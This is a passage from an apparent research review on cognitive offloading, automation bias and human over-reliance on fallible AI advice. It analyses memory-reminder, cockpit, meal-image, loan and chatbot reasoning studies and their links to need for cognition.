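If people offload to make up for a weak memory, those with less working-memory capacity should do it more. *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory* (Ball et al., 2022) found this in the circle task. People with lower capacity also did worse when relying on memory alone, and the gap disappeared when the researchers made everyone use reminders. With letters, however, *Offloading items from memory* (Morrison and Richmond) found no relation among 114 students between unaided recall and how often they took notes (a correlation of −0.01), and adding working-memory capacity did not help predict note-taking.

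The conflict could arise because the tasks test two kinds of memory. Remembering an intention requires noticing the moment to act as well as knowing what to do, whereas the letter task tests only memory for past items. The conflict could also come from a difference in feedback. The circles turned green or red to show whether a move was right, but people reciting letters got no such feedback, so those with poor memories may not have found out that their memories were poor.

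Richmond, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, gave 208 students both kinds of memory task, using similar procedures. Students with lower capacity generally gained more from offloading, but they did not offload more often in either task. So the kind of memory does not seem to explain the conflict. The researchers excluded another 155 students, many for failing attention checks or admitting to cheating. The remaining sample was large enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.19 or more.

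A weak relation between unaided recall and note-taking is still likely. Chiappe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 (*p* = 0.061). They emphasize that the relation was significant only for six-letter lists (−0.20), and explain that short lists are easy for everyone and long ones impossible. But the correlations for eight- and ten-letter lists were nearly the same, at −0.18 and −0.16.

Poorer memory can't explain much of any tendency for people low in need for cognition (NFC) to offload more, because working-memory capacity correlates at only about 0.15 with traits like NFC. Even if capacity correlated at −0.30 with offloading, that would produce a correlation of only about −0.05 between NFC and offloading.

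### Confidence in one's own memory

Risko and Gilbert proposed that people choose between their own memory and an aid by judging which will serve them better. On this metacognitive account, the choice depends on people's beliefs about their memory and the aid, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Someone with an excellent memory who thinks it is terrible would therefore set a lot of reminders.

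In an experiment described in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), participants did the circle task from memory and predicted their accuracy, and later did it again with the option of reminders. Those who had predicted lower accuracy set more reminders, although the predictions were unrelated to their actual accuracy (a correlation of −0.01). *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) reports the same link among people who received no instructions about reminders and had to think of the strategy themselves.

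Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, studied when people go back to stored information. Participants learned lists of 40 word pairs and could save up to half of each list on the computer. In the test, they gained 20 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 3 for requesting a hint from the saved pairs. Because a right answer scored 40 points more than a wrong one, a hint improved the expected score if it raised the chance of being right by more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. Participants saved the harder pairs, and in later experiments that collected confidence ratings, those ratings predicted when they used the saved information.

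Some studies found no link between confidence and offloading. Richmond and colleagues found that people who underestimated their memory did not offload more often in either task. Chiappe and colleagues found that confidence did not predict note-taking, but they had asked students how accurate they expected to be in a part of the task where notes were allowed. A student who planned to write everything down could be very confident while thinking poorly of her memory. Students' reported motivation to get the letters right did predict note-taking (β = 0.20, *p* = 0.02). This fits badly with the idea that people take notes to avoid effort, and suggests that some do it because they care about the result.

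### Changing what people believe about their memory

In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020) tested whether low confidence causes offloading by giving students false feedback. They had 159 students do three memory tests. After each test, they told one group that it had done better than about 79% of other students and another that it had done worse than about 79%, regardless of the real scores. A third group got no feedback. All three groups then did the pattern copy task, which the researchers presented as another memory test.

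The feedback changed what students thought of their memories but did not significantly change how often they opened the pattern, which averaged 5.39 times after bad feedback, 5.14 after none and 5.09 after good feedback (*p* = 0.35). The metacognitive account predicts this order, and the gap between the bad-feedback and good-feedback groups is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it can't rule out one this small.

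Feedback did change what students said they had done. Of those who named one strategy, 77% of the bad-feedback group said they had mostly looked again instead of memorizing, compared with 45% of the good-feedback group. With no feedback, students' reports matched their behavior moderately well (a correlation of 0.40 with the number of looks), but in the other two groups the correlations were close to zero. This is another reason to doubt surveys, since people's opinion of themselves seems to affect how they describe their offloading.

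Feedback about the task itself seems to work better. In a 2020 experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, researchers made practice on the circle task easy or hard, then gave people truthful feedback worded to encourage or discourage them. Those who ended up more confident set fewer reminders. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that people's experience of a task guides their choices more than their general beliefs about their memory do. If that is right, a trait questionnaire is less likely to predict offloading, because it measures only what people are like in general.

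### Paying people to use their memories

Underconfidence can't explain all unnecessary reminders. In the same 2020 experiment, people who had easy practice and encouraging feedback became overconfident, yet they still took reminders more often than their scores justified. Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert suspected that they were avoiding the effort of remembering. They reasoned that if people set too many reminders only because they misjudge their memories, paying them for points should change nothing, because they are already choosing what they think will earn the most. If they are also avoiding effort, payment should lead some of them to make the effort.

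When Sachdeva and Gilbert paid people according to their performance, the reminder bias shrank but did not disappear. This is the most direct support for the miserliness account from any of the memory tasks, because it means unpaid participants gave up points to avoid some thinking. In the inequality from the first section, the lost points are part of *c*, and people accept the loss when *k*(*u* − *a*) is larger.

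Other motives may also lead people to choose reminders. When reminders earn 5 points, Hugo can take a certain 5 or rely on his memory for a 60% chance of 10. A cautious person might prefer the certain points without minding the effort of remembering. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, by Engeler and Gilbert (2020), raises this possibility, and also suggests that people may want to avoid looking stupid or be unable to do the arithmetic. Pay may also have made people work out the trade-off more carefully, in which case part of the improvement came from better arithmetic and not from more effort at remembering.

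The number of reminders people set depends on how much they need them as well as how much they like them. In one experiment, older adults set more reminders than younger adults, but their memories were worse. Measured against the choices that would have earned them the most points, they were less biased toward reminders than the younger adults. A study that only counted reminders would have made the older adults look more inclined to avoid mental effort.

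### Training people to judge their memories

Engeler and Gilbert tried to reduce the reminder bias by teaching people how good their memories were. Participants predicted their score before each practice round and then learned whether they had been over- or underconfident. Their predictions improved, but they still took too many reminders.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tried again with a shorter, five-round training, a revised task and a £1 bonus for the top half of scorers, which they hoped would make effort matter less. In their first experiment, with 164 people, reminder bias averaged 0.81 points after training and 1.60 after ordinary practice. The trained group was still significantly biased toward reminders.

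In the second experiment, with 416 people, the average bias was 1.13 after the full training and 0.79 after ordinary practice. This difference was in the wrong direction but was not significant. Training did bring people closer to their own best strategy, regardless of whether they had been using too many reminders or too few. The average distance was 1.99 points with training and 2.42 without. However, Ngai and Gilbert had not planned this analysis, and the difference only just passed a one-tailed test. There is stronger evidence that training made people better judges of their memory. The average error in their predictions fell from about 25 percentage points to 19. Making predictions without learning the score did not reliably help, and telling people that they had been over- or underconfident added nothing to showing them the score.

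The bonus may explain why training affected reminders here and not in the earlier study, but the task had also changed. Nobody has compared training with and without pay. If the bonus did matter, teaching people about their memories would have less effect on their use of everyday reminders, which nobody pays them to avoid.

### Whether people who offload in one task offload in another

If a general dislike of effort drives offloading, someone who sets many reminders should also look at a pattern many times. Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), in *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, tested this with 65 students, who did both tasks on two consecutive days. People were consistent within each task, with correlations between the two days of 0.70 for reminders and 0.88 for looks at the pattern. The correlation between the tasks was only 0.17 on the first day and 0.19 on the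 second, and neither was significant.

Meyerhoff and colleagues conclude that a single common factor can't explain offloading, but their study was designed to detect correlations of 0.35 or more. On the first day, the 95% confidence interval was −0.10 to 0.41, and the Bayes factors were inconclusive. Correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation for both days combined from 0.20 to 0.25. Some of this correlation may come from memory rather than motivation, since people with a shorter memory span tended to offload more in both tasks, although the relation was not significant for reminders on the first day.

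A weak common tendency would limit how well NFC could predict offloading. If the correlation of 0.20 is real and comes from one tendency that matters equally in both tasks, that tendency would correlate at about 0.45 with offloading in each, since 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20. If NFC correlated at −0.30 with the tendency and affected offloading in no other way, its correlation with reminders or looks would be about −0.13. A study would need more than 420 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, slightly more than any experiment in this section had.

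### The missing measurement

NFC has hardly been tested in these tasks. Meyerhoff and colleagues, Grinschgl and colleagues, Morrison and Richmond, and Ngai and Gilbert did not measure it. Chiappe and colleagues gave their students personality and self-control questionnaires before the letter task but did not report the results.

*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) found that people high in compulsivity, a tendency toward repetitive thoughts and habits that are hard to control, set fewer reminders. Overconfidence explained only part of this. Researchers could study NFC the same way by adding the 18-item scale to the version of the circle task where reminders reduce the points earned, then testing whether low scorers have a larger reminder bias than high scorers with the same confidence. They could also pay half of the participants, since pay should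 shrink the bias most among the people who dislike effort most.

Even this test might find little, because remembering that circle 7 goes to the left is not the kind of thinking the NFC scale measures. In a 2015 experiment by Storm and Stone, people who had saved one list of words on a computer remembered the next list better, apparently because saving had freed some of their memory. Someone who loves hard thinking may therefore have good reason to set reminders, to keep her mind free for something more interesting.

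## Decision aids that are sometimes wrong

The aids in the memory tasks never gave wrong advice, though using a reminder could lose participants a few points. The miserliness account's second prediction is that when aids do make mistakes, people low in need for cognition (NFC) accept more wrong answers because they avoid the effort of checking. The idea that people follow faulty machines to save effort predates chatbots and comes from research on cockpits.

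### Errors of omission and commission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias, the errors people make because they rely on an automated aid. Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two kinds. People make an omission error when an aid fails to detect a problem and they miss it too. They make a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

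In the report's first experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or their plane passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the monitor could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could check any instruction by glancing at the screen.

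The monitor gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and 23% followed all six.

Still, students who had the monitor responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those who didn't (88.7 compared with 83.7), because it helped on the many events it got right.

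### Saving effort or looking elsewhere

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick explained automation bias as taking the "road of least cognitive effort", which applies the miserliness account to cockpits. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka also compared automation bias to social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard when others share the task. On this view, operators treat the automated monitor like a colleague who is already watching the gauges.

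Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds. These correlations were between 0.44 and 0.66, though the students gave the ratings after the task. Students who thought the monitor was wrong more often made fewer errors. Skitka's summary reports the opposite, but the measure was the percentage of events students thought the monitor got wrong, and it correlated negatively with errors.

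Other results are harder to explain as saving effort. Students with the monitor found the task just as difficult as those without it, reported trying just as hard, and were no better at following the target with the joystick. If the monitor saved them effort, they didn't notice the saving or use it to follow the target better.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested remedies. Having a partner watch the screen too didn't affect either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students whose training required them to check every instruction still followed 3.31 of six wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among students who had only been told that they could check. Those who had also learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59. The training didn't reduce omission errors. Learning about commission errors may have helped because some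 students hadn't realized how easily they make them.

Divided attention is the main rival explanation. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A student tracking a target with a joystick may miss a gauge because she is working hard on the tracking. Motivation probably matters as well. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, this finding came from a later analysis, and the researchers' own attempt to vary accountability had no significant effect.

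If people follow faulty aids mostly to save effort, those low in need for cognition (NFC) should make more of these errors. If the cause is mostly competition for attention, NFC should matter little, since it is unrelated to how well people switch between tasks. The cockpit researchers asked students about the task and the monitor but not about how much they liked thinking, so these predictions were not tested until later research on AI.

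### Meal images and cognitive forcing functions

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, is the study that later work draws on most. It argued that people rarely think through each recommendation from an AI and instead form a general impression of whether to trust the AI. Explanations may therefore do little good, because people can take the mere presence of one as a sign that the AI is competent.

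Their remedy was the cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before they can follow an aid's recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which are pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then picked a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavor. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the one with the second most.

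Suppose the photo shows rice, chicken and carrots. The AI lists only chicken and carrots and recommends replacing the carrots. Participants needed little knowledge to notice that rice was missing from the list, but they had to compare the list with the photo.

The researchers compared six designs. In one, participants worked without AI. In two others, the advice appeared at once with an explanation, which gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavor for each suggested replacement. One of these also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The other three were forcing functions with the same explanation:

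- *On demand*: the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- *Update*: the participant made a decision first, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- *Wait*: the advice appeared after 30 seconds, during which the participant could think about the photo.

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each. The first question in a block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. The table shows the results for the first choice, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate:

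| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When people saw wrong advice with explanations alone, they almost never found the right ingredient, although about half of those without AI did. Forcing functions more than tripled the rate, but it was still well below the rate for people without AI. They didn't improve accuracy over all questions, so people seem to have lost elsewhere what they gained when the advice was wrong. People also did best against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least.

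### Who followed the wrong advice

After the first block, participants answered four NFC questions, and the researchers split the participants at the median score. The researchers presented this as a check for unfairness, since an interface that demands more thought might mostly help people who already like thinking.

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of meals on which people with high need for cognition got both choices right from 2% to 11%, a significant increase. Among people with low need for cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

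This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each group's gain separately but did not test the difference between them. Based on the standard errors they report, the six-percentage-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. On the first choice alone, forcing functions helped both groups significantly and by similar amounts (21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers).

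The same analysis contains a larger difference that Buçinca and colleagues did not test or discuss. This is what people did about the first choice when the advice was wrong:

| | Followed the wrong advice | Made a different mistake | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High NFC, explanations | 77% | 16% | 8% |
| Low NFC, explanations | 50% | 38% | 9% |
| High NFC, forcing functions | 57% | 15% | 29% |
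| Low NFC, forcing functions | 37% | 39% | 26% |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because the figures are adjusted averages. With explanations alone, people who scored high on need for cognition followed wrong advice on 77% of these questions, compared with 50% for low scorers, which is the reverse of what the account predicts. This 27-point gap is about three and a half times its standard error, and with forcing functions the gap is 20 points in the same direction. Nonetheless, a 2025 paper on students' reliance on AI cites the study as showing the opposite. The confusion is understandable, because the researchers emphasize that forcing functions helped high scorers more, which a reader could easily take to mean that low scorers rely on AI more.

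Low scorers found the right ingredient about as often as high scorers did (9% against 8%). When they didn't follow the AI's wrong answer, they nearly always gave another wrong answer, so they were not better skeptics. People who worked without AI were right about half the time.

### Attention, skill and random clicks

This pattern could arise if some people answer without paying attention. Someone who clicks at random on a list of ten ingredients picks the right answer 10% of the time and the AI's wrong answer 10% of the time, so by the usual measure they hardly over-rely on AI.

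Suppose that low scorers behaved exactly like high scorers, except that 40% of their answers were random clicks. The result can be compared with what low scorers did when they had explanations alone:

| | High scorers | High scorers with 40% random clicks | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% | 42% | 38% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 9% | 9% |
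| Right when the AI was right | 85% | 55% | 57% |

The figures in the last row are calculated. High scorers chose the right ingredient on 66% of all questions and on 8% of the quarter where the AI was wrong, so their accuracy on the rest must have been about (0.66 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.57 for low scorers.

The 40% is the number that makes the first row match, and the next two rows follow partly from the first. The last row is a separate check, and it matches within two points. Low scorers were also much less likely to take the AI's advice when it was right, so it seems more likely that they weren't following the advice closely than that they were good at spotting errors.

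Careless participants would also tend to land in the low-NFC group, because random answers to the NFC questions average near the middle of the scale, while attentive people usually score above it. The researchers removed 49 of their 260 recruits for picking an ingredient that wasn't on the plate on more than 55% of the questions. But if about half of the listed ingredients weren't on the plate, most people who clicked at random would have stayed under that limit.

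The calculation doesn't show that two in five low scorers' answers were random, because the same figures could arise if low scorers lost track of the task more often, misread the photos, or found the interface confusing. They did rate the task as harder than high scorers did (3.10 against 2.62 out of 5) and the system as more complex.

Lack of skill alone is a less convincing explanation. Someone who is paying attention but knows little about carbohydrates has good reason to take the AI's advice, so poor skill should raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice, but low scorers accepted less of both. Skill could matter if people overestimated their knowledge and trusted their own wrong answers, but low scorers reported slightly, though not significantly, more trust in the AI than high scorers did.

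High scorers' behavior also needs explaining, since people who enjoy thinking might have been expected to compare the AI's list with the photo. They may have thought hard about the AI's explanations instead. These were about flavor and carbohydrate savings, so a person could study them carefully and never notice a missing ingredient. Following the advice was also sensible, because it gave the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 42% for people working alone, and the best performer in each batch won a $3 bonus. A high scorer who noticed that the AI was usually right could reasonably have stopped checking.

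Attention can therefore raise or lower acceptance of advice. People have to read advice before they can follow it, so the least attentive accept little of it. More attentive people accept more, including the mistakes, and the most attentive check the advice and start to reject the mistakes. High scorers will over-rely more if NFC mainly separates the first group from the second, but less, as the account predicts, if it mainly separates the second from the third.

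### Loan applications

If careless answering produced much of the difference between the groups, the difference should shrink in a study that screens people strictly. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Federico Cau and Lucio Davide Spano kept only people who passed all five attention checks.

The 288 participants decided whether to approve loan applications, each with eleven pieces of information such as income and credit history. Some worked alone, and some saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy. The rest saw all of this plus one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applications, the weight of each piece of information, an if-then rule, or changes to the application that would have reversed the AI's prediction. Participants practiced on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, then judged eight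 more for a bonus of £0.12 per correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 83% of the time, but chose the applications so that it was right on only five of the eight.

Cau and Spano expected high scorers on the six-item NFC form to be more accurate and to find the task easier. They found neither effect (*p* = 0.78 and *p* = 0.47), whether they split people at the median or used full scores. The accuracy estimate is fairly precise. If low scorers were right on 60% of the loans, the 95% confidence interval would put high scorers between about 56% and 65%.

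The researchers had also expected low scorers to give the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy more weight than its explanation, since explanations take effort to read. But both groups ranked the details of the application first, the explanation second and the other AI information last. These rankings are self-reported, so they may partly reflect what sounds sensible.

Two groups can make equally accurate decisions with an AI's help but differ in how often they follow its wrong advice. Suppose one group accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while another accepts 70% and 43%. If the AI gives five right and three wrong recommendations, both groups make the right decision about 65% of the time. Cau and Spano's hypotheses about NFC covered accuracy, difficulty and the ranking, but not how often each group followed the AI when it was wrong.

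In an experiment on job applications, with explanations that people could open on request, need for cognition (NFC) made no difference to accuracy or overreliance. In a maze-solving experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that NFC changed the effect of explanations on overreliance in hard mazes.

Cau and Spano suggest that the loan task may have been too complex for NFC to matter, and they point out that few participants had any experience with loans. Extra thought may not help much when people don't know how to tell a good applicant from a bad one, so those who enjoy thinking would be about as accurate as those who don't. In the meal task, by contrast, anyone who looked carefully at the photo could catch the AI's mistake. The attention checks could also explain the different results, but the two studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show which explanation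 is right.

### High scorers who say they rely on AI more

Another result that runs against the account comes from McGowan's (2025) master's thesis, *The Effect of Need for Cognition & Need for Affect*. Participants filled in questionnaires about NFC, need for affect (a willingness to approach emotional experiences), trust in AI, and reliance on AI. People with higher NFC reported relying on AI more, but NFC had no significant relation to trust. Need for affect was related to trust but not to reliance.

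McGowan worried that people who rely on AI may accept wrong information without further analysis, and she concluded that people who think a lot may need protection from this. But the questionnaire measured how people see their own reliance, which may include asking AI many questions and checking every answer. Liu and Hou explained the positive correlation in their survey in a similar way, saying that students who used chatbots to test their own ideas would score high on both measures.

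The pattern could also arise because people who enjoy thinking are better at getting useful work out of a chatbot and so have good reason to rely on it. A habit of agreeing with statements could also raise both need for cognition and reliance scores, as it could in the student surveys. Careless answering is an unlikely cause, since random answers usually weaken a correlation. They could create a positive one only if attentive people tended to score above the middle of the reliance scale as well as the need for cognition scale.

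### A medical screening task without the trait

Hass's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, recorded what people did with a fallible aid but did not measure NFC. Its questionnaires covered the Big Five personality traits, risk-taking, desire for control, confidence in one's own abilities, and locus of control, meaning how far people think their lives depend on their own actions.

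In the main experiment, 244 students looked at 100 photos of skin, 48 of which showed cancer. For each photo, they could make the diagnosis themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and then saw the right answer. Hass set the aid to be right 60% of the time because students in an earlier study had diagnosed 59% of the same photos correctly. Personality predicted how much people said they trusted automation, but not how often they used it.

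This is weak evidence about NFC because the nearest trait the study measured was openness, which overlaps only partly with NFC. The study could easily have missed a link between NFC and use of the aid.

The design would be well suited to testing the miserliness account. The aid was about as accurate as the average student, so letting it make the diagnosis saved effort with almost no loss of accuracy. In the inequality from the first section, *c* is close to zero, so even a mild dislike of effort should lead people to use the aid. Adding the 18-item NFC scale would show whether low scorers used the aid more often, but not whether they checked its answers less, because students who chose the aid could not reject its answer.

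### People who leave decisions to others

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, separated the two decisions. They did not measure NFC either, but they did measure *buckpassing*, a tendency to leave decisions to others, which sounds like what the account describes. People high in buckpassing agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." The same questionnaire measures *vigilance*, or gathering information thoroughly before deciding, and *hypervigilance*, or deciding in a rushed and anxious way.

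The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed data from 810 volunteers, each of whom judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could answer at once or click to see an AI's decision, and could then click again for its explanation. The researchers prepared the decisions with ChatGPT, which got only three of 30 statements wrong. They reversed six of its correct decisions to show each participant six right decisions and four wrong ones, and they warned participants that the AI could be wrong.

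Participants looked at the AI's decision for 30% of the statements on average. People more than one standard deviation above the average in buckpassing looked for 33% of them, and people more than one standard deviation below it looked for 25%. Buckpassing significantly predicted looking by itself (*β* = 0.062 per point on a 12-point scale), but the relation was only marginal once the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI (*β* = 0.048, *p* = 0.06). Vigilance and hypervigilance did not predict looking.

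Buckpassers also spent less time on the explanations they opened, and vigilant people spent more. The effects were small. People spent an average of 14 seconds on an explanation, and those one standard deviation above the mean in buckpassing spent about 2.4 seconds less than those one standard deviation below it. Buckpassers also reported relying on the AI more, with the odds of a higher rating rising by 9% for each additional point in buckpassing.

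Self-rated knowledge mattered more than buckpassing. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average had about 1.8 times the odds of looking at the AI's decision compared with people who rated it above average. Each additional standard deviation of buckpassing multiplied the odds by only about 1.16. As with arithmetic and event planning, whether people asked for help seems to have depended a good deal on whether they thought they needed it.

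When the AI was wrong, people who looked at its decision were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't look. Some of this gap probably arose because people looked when they were unsure and would have made more mistakes anyway. But when the AI was right, those who looked were right more often than those who didn't (90% against 84%), so the wrong advice must have misled many of them.

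The result for the prediction about accepting wrong answers is inconclusive. Among people who saw wrong decisions, buckpassers did worse than people low in buckpassing, but not significantly, and Mei and colleagues say they can't tell whether buckpassers over-rely on AI as well as asking for it more. People looked at only about three statements in ten, and fewer than half of the AI's decisions were wrong, so each person saw only about one piece of wrong advice. Even with 810 participants, that provides little data for comparing the two groups.

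Careless answering could also produce part of the buckpassing result, because someone who wants to finish quickly would spend little time on explanations, whatever their personality. The researchers excluded 107 people, including those who finished unusually fast or slowly and those who gave the same extreme answer to every question about decision-making. These exclusions would remove the worst cases, but not someone who read the questions properly and then hurried through the task.

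Buckpassing and low NFC also have different causes. Mei and colleagues trace buckpassing to stress and low confidence in one's own decisions, so a buckpasser may enjoy a hard puzzle and still dread being responsible for the answer. The accountant who finds arithmetic tedious but gets it right may instead be happy to decide and want only to skip the work. Both would click the button, so they are easy to confuse in everyday life. To tell them apart, researchers would need to give both questionnaires to the same people and record who asks for advice and who takes it when it is wrong.

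## Chatbots that answer reasoning questions and give advice

In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) measured participants' NFC with a questionnaire and recorded who asked a chatbot for help and who accepted its wrong answers. The results are the strongest evidence that people low in NFC rely more on AI, but they are hard to interpret because people high in NFC tend to be better at the kind of reasoning problems the chatbot answered.

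### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had a chatbot beside each problem, which they could question as much as they liked or ignore. For each problem, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. Participants then typed in their own answer.

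The first study compared 238 people who had the chatbot with 121 who did not. In the second (485 people) and the third (450), everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen problem. About half of the participants in the second study had 30 seconds per problem, and the rest had unlimited time. In the third, about half got 20 cents for each right answer, an entry in a $20 lottery, and feedback after each problem on whether they had got it right. Including a small online replication of the first study, the experiments had 1,372 participants.

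| Share of right answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*Only people who used the chatbot at least twice. The other figures include people who never asked it anything.

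In the first study, people consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0 against 65.3 out of 100), although about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it didn't make them consult the chatbot more often. People under time pressure consulted it on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for people with unlimited time.

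Pay and feedback had a larger effect on acceptance. People who received both rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% for the others. But they also solved far more problems alone, so the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points (from 64.2% to 45.5%), compared with 12 points for the others. Because the same people got both pay and feedback, it is unclear whether trying harder or learning that the chatbot was unreliable led them to reject more wrong answers.

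### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which they define as using a tool strategically while still reasoning for oneself. The idea is part of their "Tri-System Theory", which adds AI as a third system to the intuition and deliberation of dual-process theory.

Across the three studies, when people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer on 73.2% of problems ("surrender"), rejected it and gave the right answer on 19.7% ("offloading"), and rejected it but made a different mistake on 7.1%. "Offloading" is a poor term for the second outcome, since someone who asks, rejects the answer and solves the problem herself has saved no work.

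The term "surrender" is also too broad, because it includes people who think hard, arrive at the tempting wrong answer and ask the chatbot to confirm it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are most tempted to give on their own, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong.

The first study allows a rough estimate of how much the chatbot itself changed. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all problems, but people asked on only 52.8% of them. In the later studies, people who rarely or never asked were about as accurate as people without a chatbot. If the same was true here, the whole loss came from the problems where people asked:

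14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

Out of every 100 times people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, but they would have answered correctly on their own in only about 27 of those cases. That is still a lot of harm, though much less than the surrender rate suggests.

### Need for cognition beside trust and intelligence

After the problems, participants rated five NFC statements and three about trust in AI, then took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. The table gives the first study's results as odds ratios for a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the trait. A ratio below 1 means the behavior is less likely in people with higher scores.

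| | Asking the chatbot | Following its wrong answer | Being right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | 0.65 (*p* = 0.019) | 0.74 (*p* = 0.41) | 1.86 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (*p* = 0.062) | 0.23 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.96 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (*p* = 0.007) | 3.47 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.36 (*p* < 0.001) |

People with higher NFC asked the chatbot less often. Someone who would otherwise ask on half of the problems would ask on about 39% if their NFC were one standard deviation higher. NFC did not significantly predict whether people followed the answer they got. The paper loosely describes this second result as being about adopting the chatbot's answers, but it probably comes from the same analysis of wrong answers as the results for the other two traits, because their standard errors are almost the same. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval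 0.36 to 1.51) because people asked and got a wrong answer only about 440 times.

The last column reflects several things at once. People can be right when the chatbot is wrong because they never asked it or because they asked and caught the mistake, and either way they have to solve the problem. People high in need for cognition asked less and tend to do better on the CRT, so they would be right more often even if they were just as likely as anyone else to accept a wrong answer.

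The first study also measured need for closure, which showed the opposite pattern. It was not significantly related to asking (0.96, *p* = 0.79), but people who scored higher on it were more likely to adopt what the chatbot told them (2.11, *p* = 0.036). One would expect this of people who want matters settled, but it is a single result that only just reached significance.

In the second study, the coefficient for NFC as a predictor of chatbot use was −0.07 (*p* = 0.10), compared with 0.26 for trust (*p* < 0.001) and −0.03 for intelligence (*p* = 0.52). Shaw and Nave also compared people who used the chatbot at least twice with those who used it once or never. The frequent users scored lower on NFC (3.36 against 3.57 out of 5), and the reported *p* was less than one in a billion. But the test had about 2,400 degrees of freedom and the study had only 485 people, so the test must have treated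 each person's seven answers as independent. Counting each person once gives a *p* of about 0.02. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.1 between NFC and use.

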